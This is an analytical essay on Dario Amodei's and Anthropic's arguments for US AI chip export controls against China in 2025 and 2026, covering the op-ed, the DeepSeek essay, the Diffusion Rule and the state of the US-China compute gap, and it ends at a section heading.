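# Dario Amodei on chip export controls and the US lead over China in AI, 2025–2026

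## The entente idea and the January 2025 op-ed

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, which he left to co-found Anthropic. Since October 2024 he has publicly argued that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China in AI. He has pushed hardest for export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a license for it. He wants them applied to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and to the equipment used to make those chips.

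The lead Amodei wants is in what he calls "powerful AI." *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working at a computer can do. It can independently complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

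Such a country needs a great many chips. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, over and over, against enormous amounts of data. No single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers split the work among many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips. Chris McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the compute (computing capacity) behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by about 300, so a country that cannot keep adding chips falls behind even if it keeps all the chips it has.

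### How the controls grew

Washington was restricting Chinese purchases well before Amodei took up the subject. The first Trump administration worked mostly company by company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put firms such as Huawei on its Entity List, which obliges exporters to get a license before selling them controlled goods. In 2020 BIS extended its reach to any factory in the world that used US technology to make chips for Huawei. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the aim as keeping Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC away from 5G chips and from chips more advanced than 10 nanometers. (Nanometer figures label generations of chipmaking, and smaller is newer.)

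The Biden administration moved to rules covering all of China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to high-end chips and the equipment for making them. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave weapons development, military planning and human rights abuses as the reasons. McGuire puts the line for chips at Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with a slower connection between chips. In October 2023 BIS revised the thresholds to cover those as well, and Nvidia then released the weaker H20. A further round in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips depend on, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

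### The entente

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that powerful AI could do, especially in medicine. Amodei is less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favors democracy, and some reason to worry, since it is likely to enable better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to get it is an entente, a term he takes from a then-forthcoming RAND paper.

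The entente is a coalition of democracies that seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. The coalition uses military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the US program of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. As the group grows, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

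If all that works, the democracies might make their lead durable, an "eternal 1991," after the year the Soviet Union broke up. Amodei calls this very difficult. Max Tegmark, a physicist and critic of the race to build such systems, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests. He said that others who favored it in private used the names "hegemony" and "crush China."

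### The case to the incoming administration

Three months later, in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to carry out the hardware half of this plan by keeping the chip controls and closing their loopholes. The Wall Street Journal published the piece online on January 6, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration.

Matt Pottinger gave the argument Republican credentials. He spent four years on the National Security Council staff in Trump's first term, the last two as deputy national security adviser, and led the White House's work on its shift in China policy, according to *Matt Pottinger*, his biography at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. He had earlier been a reporter in China and a US Marine, and he now chairs the foundation's China program. In The Marathon Initiative's *Matt Pottinger*, H.R. McMaster,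 who was his boss as national security adviser, credits him with driving the most important change in US foreign policy since the Cold War.

Writing to the incoming team made practical sense because its appointees could tighten or drop the chip export rules without a vote in Congress. BIS makes those rules under an existing statute. Other technology companies were already courting Trump. Just Security listed million-dollar donations to the inaugural fund from Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

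Amodei and Pottinger also tell Trump that the ban on shipping high-end AI chips to China began in his first term and widened under Biden. That is generous to Trump, since the country-wide ban on AI chips dates from October 2022, under Biden. The first-term measures targeted named companies, and Washington and the Dutch government had also kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China for some years, as Fortune (2023) reported.

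They write in the op-ed that by 2027 AI will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and able to complete tasks that would take people months or years. In the October essay, Amodei had said powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or might take much longer; the op-ed omits the second possibility. They also argue that gains in AI will likely compound, so whoever advances most in the next four years, the length of a presidential term, will be much stronger for decades.

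The op-ed gives the compounding premise half a sentence and doesn't explain how compounding would work, although much of its argument depends on it. Without compounding, a four-year head start would not by itself become a lasting advantage. Amodei had been more cautious in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than one might expect, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The argument depends just as much on when powerful AI arrives, since the time gained from export controls in 2025 matters far more if it arrives in 2027 than in 2040.

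As evidence that the controls work, the two men cite the unnamed head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his main obstacle. His remark shows that the controls hurt, but not how many months or years of delay they cause.

Most of Amodei and Pottinger's proposals concern countries other than China. They write that Chinese developers use shell companies to set up data centers in places that can still import the best US chips, and train their models there. They propose that data centers in countries China might use this way get US-designed chips only if they meet verifiable security standards and commit not to help China's AI efforts. They also want the government to track exported AI hardware and to keep the largest and most critical data centers in the United States and its closest partner countries, where they stay under American protection. Nine days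 after the op-ed, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited their purchases of AI chips.

In the US, they welcome two of Trump's campaign promises, better energy infrastructure and lighter regulation, as ways to build data centers faster. They want federal agencies to use AI for efficiency and defense. They also want the government to assess the national-security threats from AI systems, including how someone might use them against Americans. The op-ed gives the risks of powerful AI only that one sentence, though Amodei says he thinks and talks about them a lot. They do not ask for a lower threshold on the chips that China itself may buy, or for new limits on chipmaking equipment.

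### Would buyers switch to Chinese chips?

The op-ed answers only one objection, that countries and companies facing these conditions will simply buy Chinese chips. It replies that Chinese chips are worse and in short supply. Huawei's Ascend chips, the best China has, are substantially less capable than Nvidia's leading chip, and China may not be able to keep up with growing demand. The op-ed also says that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips exists outside China, and it presents this as a sign that China is struggling to supply itself.

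The point about quality was sound. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

Estimates of China's chip output differ widely. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI has since estimated 800,000 from Huawei alone, against 4.5 million from Nvidia. The government's figure was far below that estimate, but this does little to weaken the op-ed's argument, because by McGuire's calculation even 800,000 Ascend chips have only about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Much of Huawei's supply was also not made in China. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that chips are built from, in 2023 and 2024. This is consistent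 with the op-ed's view that Chinese capacity is weak, but it also shows a way around the export controls that Amodei and Pottinger do not discuss.

Their claim about clusters abroad was soon tested. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that a national AI program would run on Ascend chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the Diffusion Rule. The deputy minister's office retracted the remark, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. That summer Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to possible customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia but had closed no deals, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still warned lawmakers not to take too much comfort in China's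 small output, given its global ambitions. In December McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China owned and run by a Chinese company.

So the facts held up for at least the first year, but they support less than Amodei and Pottinger conclude from them. In January 2025 many countries could still buy Nvidia's chips and few had a reason to try Huawei's, so the missing clusters are weak evidence of what buyers would do under tight limits. The reply is stronger on supply, because a government that wanted to switch could not have found enough Chinese chips, and that will stay true as long as the shortage lasts.

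The op-ed says the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, expects the US restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing. Christophe Fouquet did give that figure to the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024. But TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China’s Chip-Making to Lag* (2024) and Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* both make clear that he meant only the ban on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, so his estimate is not evidence for the later limits on older machines.

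Fouquet, too, had a stake in the matter, because ASML loses sales to every new restriction. In September 2024 he had called the US curbs increasingly "economically motivated" (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*). Someone in his position might well stress how much the existing ban achieves.

The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Fouquet compared factories, while Epoch AI compared finished chips in 2026 and put Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia. The gap in chips is smaller because a designer can make up for older manufacturing by packing more silicon into each chip. CSIS likewise counts Huawei's 7-nanometer phone chip, which SMIC made despite controls meant to prevent it, as a real advance. The op-ed's argument doesn't depend on a gap of 10 to 15 years, since it only requires China to stay short of good chips for about four.

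This reply does not address two other objections. One concerns Beijing's incentives. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an attack on Amodei, argues that withholding American chips pushed rivals to build their own infrastructure when Washington should have been making them dependent on its products. The inferiority of Ascend chips does not answer this objection, which is that controls give China a reason to improve them. The timing weakens the objection, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2014, years before the controls, China adopted a national plan to lead in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

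The other is that buyers may adopt Chinese models without buying Chinese chips. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that such models need only be useful, available and widely adopted to change the global balance. A country could run one on Nvidia hardware and still satisfy every security condition in the op-ed. Open Chinese models therefore put in doubt Amodei and Pottinger's assumption that whoever sets the terms for chips will also set them for AI.

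### From shared benefits to terms of sale

The op-ed is much more specific than the October essay. It has a deadline, names China as the rival most likely to overtake the United States, and turns "blocking or delaying" into rules that an agency could write. It also gives the United States a more central role. The coalition of democracies becomes "the U.S. and its allies," and Washington would set the terms of the chip trade.

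The op-ed drops the offer to share the benefits of powerful AI and the comparison with Atoms for Peace. This may reflect the occasion more than Amodei's views, since a newspaper column is short and an administration that had campaigned on "America First" was unlikely to welcome a giveaway. Even so, the omission changes the plan. Other countries would now get permission to buy the best chips in return for security measures and a promise not to help China. They would no longer have to promote democracy.

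The op-ed's bigger omission is the entente's offer to China. Under the entente, an isolated adversary could eventually stop competing and receive the same benefits as everyone else, which was how the contest was supposed to end. Amodei and Pottinger offer China no such bargain, and they do not describe what should happen after the four years end.

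## How the DeepSeek essay argued from training costs to chip controls

Within weeks of the op-ed, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have refuted it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both came close to the best US models on some important tasks. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost just $5.6 million. After R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. If good models cost so little, it was hard to see what limiting China's chips could achieve. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may even be speeding up China's progress, since Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power.

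*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei published on January 29, argued that DeepSeek's success made the chip controls even more important. It began with the cost of training a model, because Amodei thought people had misread the $6 million figure.

### Why cheaper training leads to more spending

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve smoothly with more training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

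Meanwhile developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently. Amodei calls such a gain a compute multiplier: with a 2x multiplier, a company gets the same model for half the money. Most multipliers are small, around 1.2x, and a few reach 10x. A simple formula fits his example, where C is spending in millions of dollars and m is the multiplier:

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)

A company that planned to spend $100 million and then finds a 2x multiplier can spend $50 million and still score 60, or spend the full $100 million and score about 66. Amodei says that companies choose the better model, and usually raise their budgets too, because a smarter system is worth so much to them. The formula also implies that a trick known to everyone does not help the side with fewer chips catch up, because both sides then have the same multiplier m, and a side with ten times the computing power stays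 20 points ahead.

So far, companies have behaved this way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of that capacity goes to serving users rather than training models, but there is no sign that cheaper models have led anyone to buy fewer chips.

R1 needs a separate explanation because DeepSeek made it with a new kind of training. Until 2023, developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning its way to correct answers in areas such as math and coding. Companies were still spending little on this stage, so raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point," at which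 several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end once the second stage cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Amodei finds R1 much less interesting than V3 because R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with its o1 model, whereas V3 contained real engineering advances. One was better management of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Another was a more extreme use of "mixture of experts," a design in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text.

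### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut training costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about 4x a year, including gains from engineering and hardware. At that rate, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have cost a third to a quarter as much to train by January 2025. V3 was also about 2x worse than those two models on the scaling curve, so half the computing power would have been enough to reach its level. Amodei multiplied the 4x fall in cost by this 2x gap and concluded that it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8x less than the US models.

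DeepSeek put its training cost at about $6 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so the costs in the first column are illustrative.

| Cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (illustrative) | Expected cost of V3 (one eighth) | How much cheaper V3 was at $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 3.3x |
| $30 million | $3.75 million | 5x |
| $50 million | $6.25 million | 8.3x |

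By this reckoning V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $48 million, which is why Amodei calls DeepSeek "on-trend at best."

That claim is a little too strong, even on his own dates. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so only 7 to 10 months separate the two. At 4x a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the allowance for quality. That puts V3 on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million and slightly ahead of it if Sonnet cost $40 million.

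The 2x allowance for V3's lower quality is also open to question. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, scores V3 and GPT-4o almost equally on a composite of benchmarks, at 94.1 and 95.5. Amodei considers 2x generous to DeepSeek and points to real-world coding, where Anthropic found Sonnet still much better. Without the allowance, and assuming Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 was two to three times cheaper than expected. That would be a very good result for DeepSeek, but a far smaller gap than the one between $6 million and billions. Readers also have to take Sonnet's cost on the word of a DeepSeek competitor.

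The $6 million also covers only one training run. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that the major US AI companies had only two to three times as many.

Amodei also uses this point to answer the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive. If DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its US rivals, the controls can't be the main reason for its efficiency, and he credits its talented engineers instead. But DeepSeek is also weak evidence for the controls, since they had barely slowed it. He bases his case for them on the next generation of data centers, where he expected the gap in chips to grow greatly.

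### Two possible worlds

Amodei expects AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He says several US companies will have that many chips. If China has them too, he says, the world will be bipolar, with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" on each side; otherwise it will be unipolar, at least for a while, with only the US and its allies having such systems. He calls well-enforced export controls the only thing that can keep China from getting millions of chips, and therefore the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar.

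Amodei doesn't expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. He thinks that even if the US and China had equal AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and it has a larger industrial base to build on. He is more careful about lasting advantages in the unipolar world than he was in the op-ed. He says only that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

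Withholding chips from China matters more if Chinese companies can use them well, as DeepSeek can. Amodei told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five US companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them.

But the cost trend Amodei describes limits how long the controls could work. If the first such system takes 2 million chips and costs keep falling 4x a year, the same system would take 500,000 chips after one year and 125,000 after two. Costs would fall more slowly for China, because some of the decline comes from new hardware that China can't buy, but the controls would still only delay China's first such system. Amodei seems to accept this, since he told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years isn't feasible and that the US should aim for two.

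China could also steal a finished model, which the essay doesn't discuss. In the interview, Amodei says keeping state hackers away from the best models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from US counterintelligence and the models themselves. He adds that a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it. Running millions of copies would still take many chips, so the controls would matter even after a theft.

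The essay also restores part of the offer to China that the op-ed had dropped. In a footnote, Amodei writes that everyone should benefit from AI, including people under authoritarian governments, and that the goal is to keep those governments from achieving military dominance. He told ChinaTalk that a US company could keep the model on its own computers and sell China access over the internet for uses like drug development and energy production, while blocking questions about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. In the long run he wants some form of international governance, which the US would negotiate from a position of strength. Under the access arrangement, China would depend on American companies, and he does not say why Beijing would accept that.

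### Could China smuggle enough chips?

Amodei argues that the controls still matter even though DeepSeek has 50,000 chips, because they weren't designed to stop a few tens of thousands. His figures imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, so a million would cost $20 billion and five million $100 billion. He thinks a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade, but would struggle to hide $10 billion and would find $100 billion even harder.

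Amodei supports his argument with the kinds of chip DeepSeek reportedly had. His source, SemiAnalysis, described a mix of three, which DeepSeek never confirmed. About 10,000 were H100s, the standard chip in the US, and someone must have smuggled those or bought them through a shell company abroad. The H800s probably reached China before the 2023 ban. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model). Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to write out many attempted answers, so H20s may have helped make R1. Amodei wanted to ban H20s too, and the later fight over chip sales began with them.

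Amodei argues that this mix shows the controls were working and adapting, since otherwise DeepSeek would have had a full set of H100s. The mix is fair evidence that the rules changed what DeepSeek could buy, but weaker evidence that they held the company back much, because he himself thought it was not substantially more constrained than its US rivals.

The argument from scale holds up best against smuggling in the narrow sense. It fits less well with the Ascend dies that TSMC illicitly made, because Huawei got them through manufacturing orders, without moving any Nvidia chips across a border. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad. When ChinaTalk raised the example of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as Oracle's largest customer, Amodei said this worried him less for the moment because the US can cut off rented chips at once. He added that such renting would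 have to stop eventually, at least at scale. A customer that lost access would still have any models it had already trained.

### Does this feed a race?

Amodei and others who worry about AI safety had warned for years that a race would push developers to cut corners. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider asked him how he reconciled this warning with trying to beat China.

Amodei answered that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the US and China are evenly matched, it is rational for both to keep going, because the economic and military value is so high and whoever pauses falls behind. He called the usual argument against US safety laws, that China would jump ahead, "absolutely correct." With a two-year lead, he argued, the US could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could gain that lead by speeding up its own work or by slowing China's,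 and slowing China's wouldn't take time away from safety. He expected that the US would have to do some of both, and admitted that the approach might be futile.

This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. Export controls don't make anyone do that, and US companies are also racing one another. Amodei proposes legislation to address the domestic race, since one law can bind every company in the country. He sees only "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the US and China. He would still try for agreements, which might make things 10 percent safer, but he thinks only truly compelling evidence of danger to civilization could get the two governments to stop. He doesn't discuss whether the controls make Beijing less willing to talk.

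The lead also has to be long enough. Using up six months would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only one month of a seven-month lead.

### The gap in late 2026

By December 2026, near the end of the first of Amodei's two years, the world did not look much like either of his predictions. The US had far more computing power than China, but Chinese models were only months behind.

The gap in computing power is the clearer of the two. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which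 chips were inside. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which by the same figures has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

Amodei was right that the gap in chips would grow, although his estimate of two to three times compared whole companies and this one compares single sites. His threshold of "millions of chips" is harder to apply. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to estimates that Cottier and Bye use, so China did get a million chips, but they were weaker and spread over many owners. Huawei can't easily make up the difference because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply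 of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The size of the US lead in models depends on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of a model whose weights anyone can download and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so this lag roughly measures China's position. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October. Epoch AI compares the two countries directly on an index of general capability and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average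 of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

The true gap may be wider than the lowest of these numbers. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

These figures aren't comparable with the "7-10 months" in Amodei's essay, so the difference doesn't show that China has caught up a good deal. Amodei counted from Sonnet's training run to V3's, and most companies don't publish those dates. He also considered Sonnet better than V3, so his figure isn't the time China needed to match it. Raschka counts from release to release at equal scores. By that method, DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind in January 2025, the same month in which Amodei wrote of 7 to 10 months.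 Raschka's own figures do show a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for R1, but *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at its smallest around R1, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed or widened since then.

The gap in computing power is hard to reconcile with the short lag in capability. If efficiency improves 4x a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power should be about 20 months behind. A lag of three to seven months would suggest that it has roughly half to 70 percent as much. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the difference in computing power had not given the closed models a growing lead.

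There are several possible reasons. National totals include the chips that serve users, and US companies have far more users to serve. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which aren't counted in China's total. Some may also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one and is much cheaper than starting from scratch. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had done this. The extra chips may also matter more after training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match US models within the year and argued that America's real advantage was its total computing power, which it could use to transform its economy. On that view, a country with an equally good model but less computing power could run far fewer copies of it.

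None of this shows whether the controls work, because nobody knows how China would have done without them. With all the Nvidia chips they wanted, Chinese companies might have caught up or gone ahead, in which case a three-month lag would count as a success. Or they might be about where they are now, if distillation and good engineering keep them close. The gap in computing power doesn't show that the controls work either, since US companies also spend enormous sums on data centers and would probably have more chips even without the controls.

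DeepSeek's own supply problems are more direct evidence. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) says the company "cannot buy the compute it needs," and an earlier SemiAnalysis article reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Like the complaint cited in the op-ed, this shows that the controls hurt but not by how much. The controls have also given Huawei a very capable partner. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, though inference is easier to move to new hardware than training, and the code also supports Nvidia's chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, much sooner than one would guess from Amodei's remark to ChinaTalk that Chinese chips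 would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. Huawei could become DeepSeek's main supplier without matching Nvidia if it made enough chips. In September 2026 it was still short of them, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that it had put off selling them abroad.

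## Anthropic's proposals to Washington and the dispute over chip sales

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for advice on a national AI plan, giving Anthropic a chance to turn Amodei's argument into policy. Anthropic (2025) replied to the White House science office on March 6, five weeks after the DeepSeek essay. It predicted that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and called for tighter chip controls before then.

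### The March 2025 requests

The op-ed had not addressed China's own chip purchases. Anthropic now asked the government to control exports of the H20, as Amodei had in the DeepSeek essay, because the chip is very good at generating the text that reinforcement learning needs, even though it is weak for initial training. A chip has to read a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory to produce each word, so fast memory often matters more than fast calculation. Nvidia had slowed the H20's calculations to satisfy US rules but kept its memory fast.

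The other chip requests concerned smuggling through third countries. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 US chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls.

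Chip controls are less useful if China can steal the finished AI models. Anthropic therefore wanted limits on exporting certain model weights and better security at AI companies, including faster security clearances and a channel for sharing threat intelligence with US agencies. It warned that the theft of even one leading model could significantly harm the export control system. Amodei had sounded less worried a month earlier, when he told ChinaTalk that a thief would struggle to develop the next model from a stolen one.

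Anthropic also proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts by then, and it expected developers who couldn't find enough power at home to build abroad, where their models would be easier to steal. The date was ambitious, given that the following month Anthropic cited a McKinsey projection of the same 50 gigawatts for 2030.

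### The Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule already contained much of what Anthropic wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy them in places without controls. It made exceptions depending on the buyer's country. The limits below come from a White House summary (2025), and the country lists come from the law firm Perkins Coie.

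| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced US chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners | No restrictions |
| 2 | All countries not in the other tiers | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement; more for companies that met high security standards |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Strict controls |

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not models that anyone can download. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

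Amodei had earlier described the rule as of "less immediate concern to me," according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. By the end of April, Anthropic was defending it as essential. The company's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on April 30, asked the government not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips. It also suggested letting Tier 2 countries with good security buy more chips and added remote access to the problems that government agreements should address.

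Anthropic's main worry about the rule was an exemption for small orders. A Tier 2 buyer could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the country's limit. Thirty orders of that size would yield about 50,000 chips for $1.2 billion, equal to the whole country's quota and to the number DeepSeek reportedly had.

However, Mince (2025) explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that the exemption applied per final recipient and calendar year, so one company could not simply order 30 times. A smuggler would need 30 recipients, or several years. Shell companies could serve as the recipients, and Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were setting them up rapidly. Anthropic did not propose a new figure and left that to the government committee that reviews buyers.

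Anthropic also forecast that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher than countries with current ones. It credited the figure to a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and linked it to the tendency of chips to double in computing power every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to develop. The forecast is plausible for a country limited to chips like Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, but a gap that started in 2025 would reach only twofold by 2027. China also had a faster chip than the A100. In Anthropic's own comparison, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion calculations per second and the A100 performs 312 trillion.

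Anthropic's evidence that the controls had already worked was also weaker than it looked. The company cited an Epoch AI analysis that found US developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. But the country-wide controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so they can't explain a Chinese slowdown that started a year earlier. Anthropic also said in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its comments, that chip restrictions made Chinese firms use two to four times as much power for similar results. The figures come from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who attributed part of the gap to less efficient use of data, which better chips would not fix.

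### Nvidia's reply

The part of the comments about smuggling drew the most attention. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed AI chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

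Both cases were real, but neither involved large-scale AI hardware. According to TechSpot, the woman with the false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors, and Hong Kong customs officers found 70 graphics cards with the lobsters. Anthropic also cited 53,000 chips sent through South Korea for $12 million, which is about $230 per chip, or roughly 1 percent of the price of an H100.

Anthropic had a much better example in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud that Anthropic described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia servers. At Anthropic's price for H100s, $390 million could have bought at most about 17,000 chips. Nvidia mocked the baby-bump anecdote in its statement and did not mention Singapore, so the colorful anecdotes probably hurt Anthropic's case more than they helped it.

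On May 13, two weeks after the comments and two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), also promised to formally repeal and replace it. The department objected to the rule's paperwork and to the insult of placing dozens of countries in a second tier. It also issued guidance on smuggling tactics and the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, but the guidance did not cap any country's chip purchases.

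### The H20 and the case for selling

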